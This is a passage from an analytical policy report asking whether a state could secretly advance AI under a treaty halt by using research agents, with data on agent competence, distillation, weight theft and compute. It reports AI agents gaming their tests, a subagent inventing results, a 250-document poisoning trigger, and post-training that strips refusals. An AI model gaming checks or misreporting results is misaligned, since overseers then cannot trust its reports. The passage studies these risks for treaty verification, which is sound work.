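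Biology is an imperfect comparison, and most of the differences favor a covert AI program. The undergraduates in the trial had to carry out a chatbot's advice by hand, whereas a research agent writes and runs the code itself. Code that fails often wastes only minutes, compared with the days of work a failed cell culture can waste. The program's engineers would presumably know more about computing than the undergraduates knew about biology, and would use models more than a year newer. They would still have trouble recognizing a confidently stated wrong answer, because that doesn't depend on manual skill.

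### Good engineering and poor research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when no expert directs them. The test used two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data reaching a model that works on tables no longer resembles the data it was built for. The researchers who wrote each paper stated its central question without hinting at a promising approach. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days, $3,000 for model use, rented chips and the open internet to answer the question and write its own paper, which the same researchers graded as conference reviewers would.

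They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. But the agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing environments. When four rented machines kept crashing, an agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. When the researchers surveyed colleagues beforehand, nine of the eleven who answered this question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

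The agents failed at deciding what the experiments meant and what to do next. They started with ideas that resembled the authors' own early ones, then dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried several ways of detecting the change in the data, found that none worked, and concluded that no such method could work. The human reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

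In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI referee never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A manager with no research experience who read those reviews would have learned that the paper was weak, but would have had little idea which objection to act on.

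Kirgis and colleagues reran the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, and it failed in much the same way. It found a realistic dataset, which Opus 4.8 had mostly worked without, but it spent the whole budget in just over two days, leaving little for testing its best idea at scale.

Two projects are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The paper discloses that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is close. The team also lacked access to Anthropic's strongest model. Still, the scores were not borderline, and the AI referee agreed that the papers fell short.

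It is less clear how much original research a covert program needs. Its first aim would probably be to repeat what AI companies did a year or two earlier, using published methods, and agents are much better at this than at original research. The CORE-Bench results suggest this, and in earlier work several of the same researchers found that an agent could build and release an iPhone app. A program that only copies can tolerate some bad research judgment, but it would still have to choose which published methods to trust on its largest run.

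Agents also need help with better-defined work. OpenAI found that its agents needed help in more than half of their successful tasks of four to eight hours. If a project consists of ten such tasks, and each independently has a 50% chance of needing help, the chance that nobody has to step in is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand.

The effect on an inexperienced team depends on the kind of help the agent needs. Kirgis and colleagues recorded three interventions in their main experiments. They patched a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day, and asked for a more readable paper. Only the first took much technical skill. If most of OpenAI's interventions were like the other two, a novice team could handle them. If they were corrections to the agent's approach, the team would lose a large share of its successes or, worse, accept the uncorrected work.

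### Who notices a false result

A team without experts would also struggle to catch agents that game their tests, as some did in PostTrainBench. An expert often notices that a gain is implausibly large for the method and checks the data. Someone who doesn't know what gain to expect could mistake the gamed result for a breakthrough.

A simple calculation gives an idea of the damage. Let g be the share of an agent's apparent successes that are gamed, and c the chance that the team catches each of these. The share of accepted results that are sound is then

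(1 − g) / (1 − gc)

Rank and colleagues caught Opus 4.6 breaking the rules in 12 of 84 runs, so one in seven is a reasonable value for g. Suppose, as a guess, that experts catch 90 percent of such cases and novices catch 20 percent. Then about 98 percent of the results the experts accept are sound, compared with 88 percent for the novices. The gap widens because training work builds on itself. After ten accepted results, each of which depends on the one before, the chance that the whole chain is sound is 85 percent for the experts and 29 percent for the novices.

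The calculation understates the novices' problem in one respect. A team that runs many agents and keeps the highest score will pick gamed results more often than if it chose at random, because cheating is an easy way to get a high score.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant gaming in their agents' logs and code. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. In five cases a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught it each time. But these agents were writing papers and had no single score to raise. A covert program with few experts would probably rely more on automatic scores than an AI company does, because its managers can read a score more easily than they can judge an argument. That would give its agents more opportunity to game their tests.

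Some defenses don't take much expertise. A team can keep a set of test questions that the agents never see, and it can have a second model inspect each run, as Rank and colleagues did. But someone still has to investigate what the second model flags, and the agents can produce far more text than people can read. Lermen calculates that 10,000 agents working nonstop would write about 10^12 tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, while 1,000 full-time readers could get through about 10^8 words. By the same arithmetic, 100 agents would write about 5,000 tokens for every word that a staff of 20 could read. The staff could skip most of this output, but someone has to know which parts to read. Lermen also expects people to check less carefully after the first few rounds go well.

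Relying on agents may also prevent novices from becoming experts. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who do less hands-on work could lose the detailed understanding of their systems that they need to find errors. A novice whose agent writes the code, runs the experiments and fixes the faults never gets the practice that builds tacit knowledge in the first place. A covert program would have to choose between getting results sooner and training its own staff.

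### The experts a program would still need

A program with good agents would still need at least one person who has led large training runs and can decide when to stop a run, return to an earlier copy of the model, or wait. It would also need a research lead to choose which methods deserve a large run. Companies often give these two jobs to different people, but a small program might combine them. The program would also need people who can design tests for a new model and recognize suspiciously good results. Running the cluster would take an engineer who knows the hardware and technicians to replace failed parts.

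Finally, a covert program would want a specialist who knows how agents fail and can organize their work accordingly. Such specialists hardly existed a few years ago. George Mason University (2024) summarizes Ouagrham-Gormley's view that AI does not remove the expertise barrier in biological weapons, because new tools require new expertise to solve the problems they create. The same seems true of research agents. When Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve their agents' setup after the pilot runs, it put too much weight on a single example and made broad changes that missed the main problems. This specialist is probably the easiest of these experts to find or train, since so many programmers now use agents every day.

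The history of nuclear weapons programs partly supports the idea that a small core of experts could be enough. The United States had fifty to seventy good weapons designers, and the thousands of people around them did mostly practical work. Weapons programs needed a large staff because the practical problems were too varied for any small group to solve. Agents are strongest at the corresponding work in AI, such as writing code, fixing faults and running experiments, so they could replace more of the supporting staff than of the experts.

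Two to four people in each of these five roles would make a core of ten to twenty, plus technicians. This is a rough, untested estimate that assumes agents about as good as those of 2026. The technical reports on comparable Chinese models name 168 to 199 people. A core much smaller than ten would have nobody to watch a run at night or to disagree with the lead researcher. In weapons design, senior colleagues reviewed every proposal intensively before a test, and younger designers took their results to veterans for confirmation.

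Livermore's early years show what can happen to a capable team with few veterans. When the laboratory opened in 1952, its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written, but few had designed a weapon before. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed badly, and its first hydrogen bomb test, in 1954, produced less than a tenth of the expected energy. This was partly because Livermore tried new designs instead of copying proven ones. Its first success came in March 1955. A covert AI program with a small core would do better to copy, at least at first, and for that it could use people who have worked on a large run without leading one. The top companies probably employ thousands of them. To go beyond published methods, the program would need a research lead with the judgment that the agents in the Kirgis study lacked, and Luan counted fewer than 150 people he would trust to lead.

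## How a state could obtain capable research agents

A covert program with only ten to twenty experts would need agents good enough to do most of the remaining work. A state could pay a foreign company for access to such agents, download an open-weight model, or use a model from a domestic laboratory. It could also distill a foreign model, or steal one by copying its weights, the trained parameters that determine what the model does.

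A foreign provider of research agents can read what its customers ask and can cut them off, so a secret program may prefer a weaker model that it can run unobserved on its own chips.

| Route | Quality of the agent | Lag behind the best | Who can see it in use | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid access | The best on sale | None, except behind unreleased models | The provider | The provider, at any time |
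| Open-weight model | Good | About 4 to 8 months | Nobody outside the program | Nobody |
| Own laboratories | Best in the US, good in China, weaker elsewhere | None for the US, 6 to 8 months for China | Domestic staff, and inspectors if present | Only the state itself |
| Distillation | Below the model it copies | Probably several months | The provider during copying, nobody afterwards | The provider can only stop further copying |
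| Theft of weights | Equal to the stolen model | None at first | Perhaps the victim during the theft, nobody afterwards | Nobody |

### Paid access to a foreign provider

Buying access to commercial agents is the easiest route. The program gets the best ones available as soon as they are released, and the provider supplies the chips that run them.

Chinese AI developers may already be using foreign agents in this way. Anthropic reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that Alibaba used Claude to help develop its model-building infrastructure and reinforcement learning environments, and to advance its research on model architecture. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI allege in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that another developer, MiniMax, used Anthropic's coding agent for its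 internal software. If these accounts are right, even developers with many experts of their own found foreign agents useful.

But Anthropic could also see what the work was for. It reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of what it calls adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. One researcher in a national biology program used Claude to write quarterly progress reports and told it to keep the descriptions vague, but Anthropic still recognized the work and banned the account. A similar progress report on a secret training run would be strong evidence that a state had broken the agreement.

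A provider can immediately withdraw a model from everyone, but excluding one determined customer is harder. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to a second group of accounts. Still, a covert program couldn't rely on access that might end any day. Lohn suggests that China's leaders may fear relying on foreign technology that others could cut off in a crisis. A state running a covert program would have more reason to worry, because discovery of the program could itself cause the crisis.

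Providers also don't sell all their agents to the general public. Anthropic, for example, has withheld its strongest, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are somewhat weaker than the best models on sale. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that they were about four months behind. The UK government's AI Security Institute put the gap at 4 to 7 months, though only on cybersecurity tasks. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts it at about eight months for Chinese and open-weight models. These estimates use different tests and cover different groups of models, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

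The leading open-weight models are Chinese. In late September 2026, Xiaomi said its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability, just ahead of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at 45 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 44. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score on the index, 58.

How much a lag of a few months matters depends on how fast models improve. If the best time horizon doubles every D months, a model that is L months behind has a horizon equal to

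2^(−L/D)

times the best. IFP cites a doubling time of roughly seven months. At that rate, a four-month lag leaves an open-weight agent with 67 percent of the best horizon, and an eight-month lag leaves it with 45 percent. Several estimates from 2026 put the doubling time nearer four months, which would lower these shares to 50 and 25 percent. Open-weight agents may be closer than this in post-training. GLM-5.2 came within three points of Claude Fable 5 on PostTrainBench, although it had the help of a harness built for the task.

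Nobody can recall a downloaded model when an agreement begins. The weights are a file, and the model runs on any suitable chips without contacting its developer, who doesn't know how many copies exist. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An agreement could require websites to remove the file and governments to delete their copies, but inspectors could never confirm that a government had kept none. A state considering cheating would download the best models before websites removed them.

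A halt in AI development would also keep these models useful. Today an open-weight model falls further behind the best models every month, but if nobody may train better ones, the gap stops growing. Any cheater, including a state with no AI industry, could therefore use agents at least as capable as the best open-weight ones published before the agreement.

A state running a covert program might worry that a model from a rival country had been sabotaged. Lohn cites research in which 250 documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden trigger. He also cites a report that DeepSeek's model wrote less secure code when told it was working for Tibetans or Uighurs. A team with few experts would probably not notice if an agent wrote slightly faulty training code.

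### A state's own laboratories

The United States could use its companies' unreleased models, which might give it better agents than any paying customer has. China would start some months behind. Lohn puts Chinese models about half a year behind the leading American models. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood 2026) cites Epoch's figure of seven months for the average gap since 2023. IFP expects that by the end of 2026 Chinese organizations will be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos.

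China gains less from this route than the United States does, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, which lets other countries use the same agents. This would change if those developers stopped publishing the weights of their strongest models.

No foreign company can monitor or switch off a domestic model. But the developer's own staff might notice that the government had taken a copy, and inspectors might be stationed in the company. Building a successor is also harder than running an existing model. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, using cloud services. A covert program could not count on such access under an agreement.

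Other countries could set up a national laboratory to build their own agents, but the laboratory would need the same scarce experts the agents are meant to replace. Most would do better to start from an open-weight model.

### Distillation, and what American companies allege

A developer with temporary access to a provider's model can permanently copy some of its skills through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The developer can then run the new model on its own chips, where the provider can't see it.

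In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reports that Google's threat intelligence group documented similar attempts against Gemini that month. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Mahmood, MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges made through those accounts.

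More accusations followed in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Late that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). Anthropic also published new figures, some of which appear in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

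| Accused developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 16 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |

The later figures are much larger, though part of the increase may come from better detection.

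The Chinese government rejects the accusations. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson describes distillation as common practice and says American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry also called American providers' geographic restrictions unfair in a longer statement, which Global Times printed in *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. These replies defend distillation in general but don't address the alleged use of fraudulent accounts.

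The companies have said little. Moonshot declined to comment to the news agency AFP, according to *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* in The Straits Times. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to AP, according to its article *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. Alibaba also did not reply to Chen and Zhang (2026) when Anthropic first accused it in June. Their article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused too. Tian said the charge against Alibaba was meant to hold back Chinese competitors.

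Little of the evidence is independent. Most of the detail comes from companies that compete with the accused, and outsiders can't check those companies' account records. The dates in the American agencies' advisory also conflict. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after that period and months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but the advisory does not specify.

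Mahmood's evidence for distillation is indirect. V3 often identifies itself as ChatGPT, as one would expect after distillation, but a model could also pick this up from the many ChatGPT conversations on the web. He also argues that independent research would be unlikely to keep Chinese models a steady few months behind American ones. A lasting chip shortage could also produce a steady lag, and Mahmood concedes that it is hard to estimate how much distillation contributes.

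Developers in both countries seem to use the method. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a claim in the South China Morning Post that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data. The alleged scale and fraud are in dispute much more than whether distillation works.

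IFP cites an American industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven months to the American lead over China, nearly doubling the current eight-month gap. The estimate comes from an interested party, but Anthropic says its own distillation experiments also showed large gains in coding, reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than the accused developers collected.

Distillation has limits for a covert program. IFP notes that a model much smaller than the one it copies benefits less, which matters to a program with few chips. Developers also can't distill a model they can't query, and Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill the Mythos models. The American agencies recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so some of the collected data might be bad, and a program short of experts would have trouble identifying which.

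A state planning to cheat would do better to collect the answers before an agreement, because sending millions of requests to a foreign provider would be a conspicuous way to begin secret work. It could keep the answers indefinitely, as it could downloaded weights, and train on them later.

### Stealing weights, algorithms and know-how

Theft is the only one of these routes that could give a state a foreign company's unreleased model. Lohn lists weights, algorithms, the tacit knowledge needed for training, and chips as targets. He thinks the motive to steal is growing because the best models now give their owners an advantage in cybersecurity. Mythos is a particularly attractive target because China can't test it to find out what it can do.

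A state that wants agents would gain most from stealing a model's weights. It could run the model immediately, with all its abilities, without paying to train it. IFP expects foreign adversaries to prioritize stealing the weights if an American company trains a model that can fully automate AI research, because they could use that model to train their own.

Stolen algorithms and know-how are more useful for building the next model, but a state needs people to put them into practice. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing more than two thousand pages of AI trade secrets. Mahmood says the secrets covered the operation of Google's AI data centers, which is close to what a covert program's cluster operators would need to know. Ding told a Chinese chat group that "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. The history of nuclear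 weapons suggests that replicating it would have been harder than he made it sound.

A well-resourced state could probably steal a model. IFP says that such states can already do this and that AI companies can't prevent it, while Scher thinks company security is unlikely to stop them. Mahmood goes further, citing insiders who believe that foreign states regularly steal frontier weights, though without a documented case.

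Stolen weights don't include the harness or the software that runs the model efficiently across many chips, so the state would have to steal or rebuild both. The developer might also discover the theft. Other governments would then know which agents the state had and might look harder for the chips running them.

### Covert post-training

A state could use post-training to adapt whichever model it starts with to its own work. This takes much less computing power than training from scratch, because the model can already use language, recall facts and write code, and training it to apply these abilities differently takes far less data.

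DeepSeek has published costs for both stages. Training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Turning V3 into R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, took another 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000, about 5 percent of the cost of V3. The NSA, CISA and FBI call the V3 figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data from distillation. Neither figure includes salaries.

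Training a model in a narrower skill can cost less. In 2025, the company Together AI and the research group Agentica used reinforcement learning to turn the open-weight model Qwen3-32B into a coding agent called DeepSWE. The training took six days on 64 H100 chips, or about 9,200 chip-hours, which would cost about $18,000 at the same rental price. The model's success rate at fixing bugs in real software rose by about 20 percentage points, to 42 percent.

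A covert program with 1,000 H100-equivalents would need about six days to match R1's chip-hours and just over nine hours to match DeepSWE's. Even 16 chips, the most that the MIRI draft treaty allows in an undeclared cluster, could match DeepSWE's total in 24 days. But 16 H100s have only 1.28 terabytes of memory in total. That is barely enough to run a trillion-parameter model and too little to train one by ordinary methods, so a cluster that small could adapt only smaller models.

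The draft treaty's ceiling on post-training, 10^23 FLOP, would make only some of this work illegal. DeepSWE's chip-hours come to at most 3×10^22 FLOP at the chip speed the draft assumes. R1's come to about 1.6×10^23 FLOP if its chips performed as many operations per hour as V3's, though they probably performed fewer because much of reinforcement learning consists of generating text.

These costs are for results that were good by 2025 standards. IFP describes the reinforcement learning behind American frontier models as compute-intensive, so a program would have to spend much more to bring an open-weight model to the current frontier this way.

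A covert program could use post-training to teach an agent to work with its private codebase, whose tools and conventions the agent's original developer never saw. Existing software tests could score the agent's attempts, so experts would not have to grade each one.

A state could also train the agent to write fast code for unusual chips. A covert program may have to use whatever hardware it can hide, and models have probably seen much less code for other chips than for Nvidia's. The developers can automatically check whether new code gives the right answer and how long it takes to run. Anthropic says that Alibaba's distillation campaign also targeted chip-level code, along with software engineering and long tasks, so at least one large developer seems to have thought these skills worth training.

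The third use is to remove refusals. AI companies train models to decline some requests, and an agreement might require models to decline prohibited AI research. Scher thinks that training models to refuse, or to lack the relevant skills, would have significant robustness problems. A state that holds the weights can train them further without the developer's consent. This probably takes the fewest resources of the three changes, since the model already has the abilities and only has to stop refusing. A distilled model may not need the change at all because, according to Anthropic, the original model's safeguards do not carry over to it.

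Post-training is less effective at giving a model abilities it lacks altogether. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models were more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt, but when both had many attempts, the original models solved at least as many problems. The training had mostly made the models more reliable at things they could already do occasionally. The study's reinforcement learning runs were small by present standards, and longer ones may achieve more, but a model that never succeeds at a task earns no rewards to learn from. The study also found that distillation from a stronger model could add new ways of reasoning.

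The judgment of a lead researcher would be especially hard to train this way. An agent can't start thousands of large training runs to learn which ones justify the chips they use, as it can try thousands of code changes and learn from each result within minutes. Records of past runs might help, but a new covert program has few of its own, so it would have reason to steal a company's experiment logs as well as its model weights.

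## How much hidden compute an automated workforce would use

However a state obtains its research agents, they need chips to run on. A covert program has few chips and must divide them between running the agents (inference compute) and training and testing the models the agents are working on (experiment compute).

The compute needed to run agents is fairly easy to estimate, and for an efficient model it is small. It is much harder to estimate how many experiments the agents would need, or how far a large number of agents could make up for a shortage of chips for experiments. The one attempt to measure this substitution at AI companies produced opposite answers from the same data.

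### How many agents one chip can run

The basic calculation is a division:

agents per chip = tokens written per chip per day / tokens written per agent per day

DeepSeek published the figures for the top half in early 2025, and Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reprints them. Over 24 hours at the end of February, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models generated 168 billion tokens for users. They ran on an average of 226.75 servers with eight Nvidia H800s each, or 1,814 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips. Each chip therefore generated about 93 million tokens a day, or 1,070 a second.

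An agent that writes 50 tokens a second around the clock produces 4.32 million tokens a day, so one chip could support about 21 such agents. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, each agent would cost $2.24 a day.

That speed is a little optimistic. DeepSeek's service wrote only 20 to 22 tokens a second for each user, and a faster service would have needed more chips. *InferenceX Articles*, from the AI chip benchmarking firm SemiAnalysis, explain that a server handling many conversations at once gets more total work out of each chip but runs each conversation more slowly. A covert program could accept the slower speed and run about 50 agents per chip. It would get the same number of tokens, but any task whose steps depend on one another would take more than twice as long.

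A single chip could not do this, because V3 is too large to fit in its memory. The figure of 21 is an average over a large group of chips that share the model and serve many agents together. The group doesn't have to be as large as DeepSeek's. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a test on 96 H100s in which an eight-chip server generated 22,300 tokens a second. DeepSeek's own servers averaged about 14,800 when generating text. The test used short inputs of 2,000 tokens, which made the work easier, but it shows that outsiders could roughly match DeepSeek's serving system within about two months, using open-source software that a covert program could also download.

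### Long records and large models

Agents are harder to serve than people who chat. DeepSeek's users sent 608 billion tokens that day, or 3.6 for every token the models wrote. A research agent has to read code, error messages, papers and the record of its earlier steps, so its ratio of input to output tokens is probably much higher.

DeepSeek's servers each averaged about 73,700 tokens a second while reading. At these speeds, reading took up about 95 of the 227 servers and writing the rest. If an agent read 20 tokens for each one it wrote, reading would take four times as much chip time as writing, and the number of agents per chip would fall from 21 to about 7. Saving the model's work on earlier text would make this drop smaller, because an agent mostly rereads things it has seen before. DeepSeek could reuse saved work for 56 percent of the input.

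Long records also slow down text generation, because the model reads stored data about everything earlier in the conversation to produce each new token. The average record in DeepSeek's service was 4,989 tokens long. An agent well into a project might have a record of 100,000 tokens, which takes up 20 times as much memory, so far fewer agents fit on the same chips.

Larger models also need more chips per agent, because their parameters take up more memory and the arithmetic for each token grows with the number of parameters the model uses to produce it. A state that wanted to run the strongest open-weight agent of 2026 would probably need more chips per agent than V3 required.

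Better software reduces the compute an automated workforce needs. SemiAnalysis tracked DeepSeek's V4 after its release and found that it ran faster as engineers tuned the serving software, which took thousands of hours. Most of their improvements went into public code, so a covert program would benefit even without engineers who could do the same work.

### What research projects have cost

Actual research projects have cost far more than $2.24 a day. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol spent roughly $60 an hour, enough to rent 30 chips at $2 an hour each. The two Claude Opus 4.8 projects cost at most about $10 an hour, enough for five chips.

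These prices overstate the chips involved because they also cover the provider's development costs and profit. But a single project can involve several agents, and the models are probably larger than V3. An agent that runs its own project might need anywhere from a twentieth of a chip to ten chips. Two hundred such agents would need about ten chips at the low end and 2,000 at the high end, twice as many as in the hidden 1,000-chip cluster considered earlier.

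AI companies could narrow this range but have not published the data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), an economics study of how AI might speed up its own development, found no public figures on how much inference compute the companies use for research. It does cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. The rest went to final training runs.

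### When extra labor stops helping

Economists describe the relation between labor and compute with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. The usual one for this problem is

R = (aL^r + (1 − a)K^r)^(1/r), with r = (s − 1)/s

R is research output, L is labor from people and agents, K is experiment compute, and a is the weight on labor. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use s percent more compute per worker.

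When s is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. When s is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits research output, however much of the other is added. The table gives research output for equal weights (a = 0.5) and compute fixed at 1.

| Labor | Output if s = 0.5 | Output if s = 0.83 | Output if s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
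| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.77 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 5.99 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | No ceiling |

A program with a tenth of the labor needed to match its compute gains a lot from agents at every value of s in the table. Raising its labor to 1 multiplies output by 5.5 if s is 0.5, and by 2.3 if s is 2. A further hundredfold increase in labor less than doubles output if s is 0.5, but multiplies it by 30 if s is 2. If labor and compute are complements, agents help a program short of experts a great deal until its labor matches its compute, and hardly at all after that.

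The shortage of experts grows with the size of the cluster. Twenty experts have 50 chips each in a cluster of 1,000 chips and 25,000 each in a cluster of 500,000. By this reasoning, a large covert program has far more to gain from agents than a small one, whose few experts may already be enough to use all its chips.

The formula treats labor as a single quantity, but a cheater could have plenty of one kind and too little of another. The agents in the Kirgis study supplied plenty of engineering but showed poor judgment, and adding more of them would not have fixed that. Cunningham and colleagues list this as a possible bottleneck, since agents may help with only some parts of research. They also point out that some improvements have a low limit. If a program's chip-level code already runs at 50 percent of the chip's capacity, agents can at most double its speed, however many of them work on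 it.

### Opposite results from the same data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure s for AI research. They collected data on wages, headcount and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, then looked at how each company's ratio of compute to staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to researchers.

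In their first version, K is the amount of research compute. The companies bought much more compute per employee as its price fell, and the estimate of s is 2.58, which would make labor and compute strong substitutes.

Their second version counts experiments close to the size of the company's largest models. A company that trains bigger models also needs bigger experiments, so the same chips pay for fewer of them. The number of such experiments is

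E = x × research compute / training compute

where x allows for learning from smaller tests. If results from experiments a thousandth of the full size carry over reliably, x is 1,000. Measured this way, compute did not get cheaper. The price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies still shifted their spending from staff to compute, as they would if they couldn't do without the experiments. The estimate of s drops to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra labor would achieve nothing without more experiments.

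The 27 observations, one per company per year, can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct measure of research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" because this assumption holds the number of large experiments almost constant.

The estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments implies a ratio of nine to one for that year instead of one to three. Part of the difference probably comes from what each source counts as research. The method depends only on changes in the ratio, so an error by the same factor every year would not affect the result. But sources disagree so much about a single year that nobody can say with confidence how the ratio changed over a decade.

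The first estimate also depends on the sample period and on how the price of compute is calculated. It falls to 1.49, with a large margin of error, when the sample begins in 2020. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, it fell to 0.89, slightly on the complements side, although they describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar. Both later joined Cunningham's team, which describes these findings as inconclusive in its paper.

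Which version fits a covert program probably depends on its goal. A program repeating methods that AI companies have already used at full scale may need only careful small tests to get them working, because others have already run the large experiments. If it wants to go beyond published methods, it needs large experiments of its own, and the second version is the safer guide.

### Reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck

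In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues against a tight limit. He was replying to an essay by Epoch AI, before Whitfill and Wu's paper appeared. The essay used an estimate of s from American manufacturing, 0.7, to illustrate how strongly two inputs can depend on each other. At about that value, with equal weights, unlimited AI labor could make AI software improve only about six times as fast as before.

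Davidson thinks a ceiling that low is implausible. An unlimited supply of excellent researchers could improve every part of the code, design better experiments, run them at smaller sizes and stop the bad ones early. Factories have no real equivalent for most of this. He thinks s is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which puts the ceiling at 32 times the original speed or higher. If s is 0.83, a hundredfold increase in labor multiplies output by six.

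He also objects that economists usually base their estimates on data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies by about a factor of two, while AI could multiply research labor by many thousands. The estimates also cover only adding workers, not making them smarter or faster. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would go six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. The survey is less encouraging for a cheater, because a covert program that lacks good researchers and has agents with poor judgment would not have the talent needed for that speedup.

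Better algorithms can also reduce the compute an experiment needs. If they let a program train an equally capable model with half the compute, it can run twice as many experiments of that kind on the same chips. The usual objection is that only near-frontier experiments matter, and those need more and more compute. Davidson replies that the world has been able to run fewer near-frontier experiments over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. If such experiments were essential, he argues, algorithms should have improved more slowly.

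Even so, he gives only a 10 to 40 percent chance that AI could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. (Effective compute counts gains from better algorithms as if they were extra chips.) A covert program would need far less than that, so agents could still be very useful to a cheater even if his doubts are justified.

Later work has not settled the question. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed, and Scher says nobody has publicly established how far compute limits frontier research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experiment compute out of its model and acknowledges that this is an important restriction.

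Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress with no growth in staff or training compute, which is roughly the position of a program with a fixed stock of hidden chips. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. By their rough calculation, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent to sustain this acceleration. The actual gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. They stress that both numbers are uncertain, and they also think the gain has been rising, so a program whose agents are too weak for this today might manage it later without more chips.

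### Cheap discoveries and expensive confirmation

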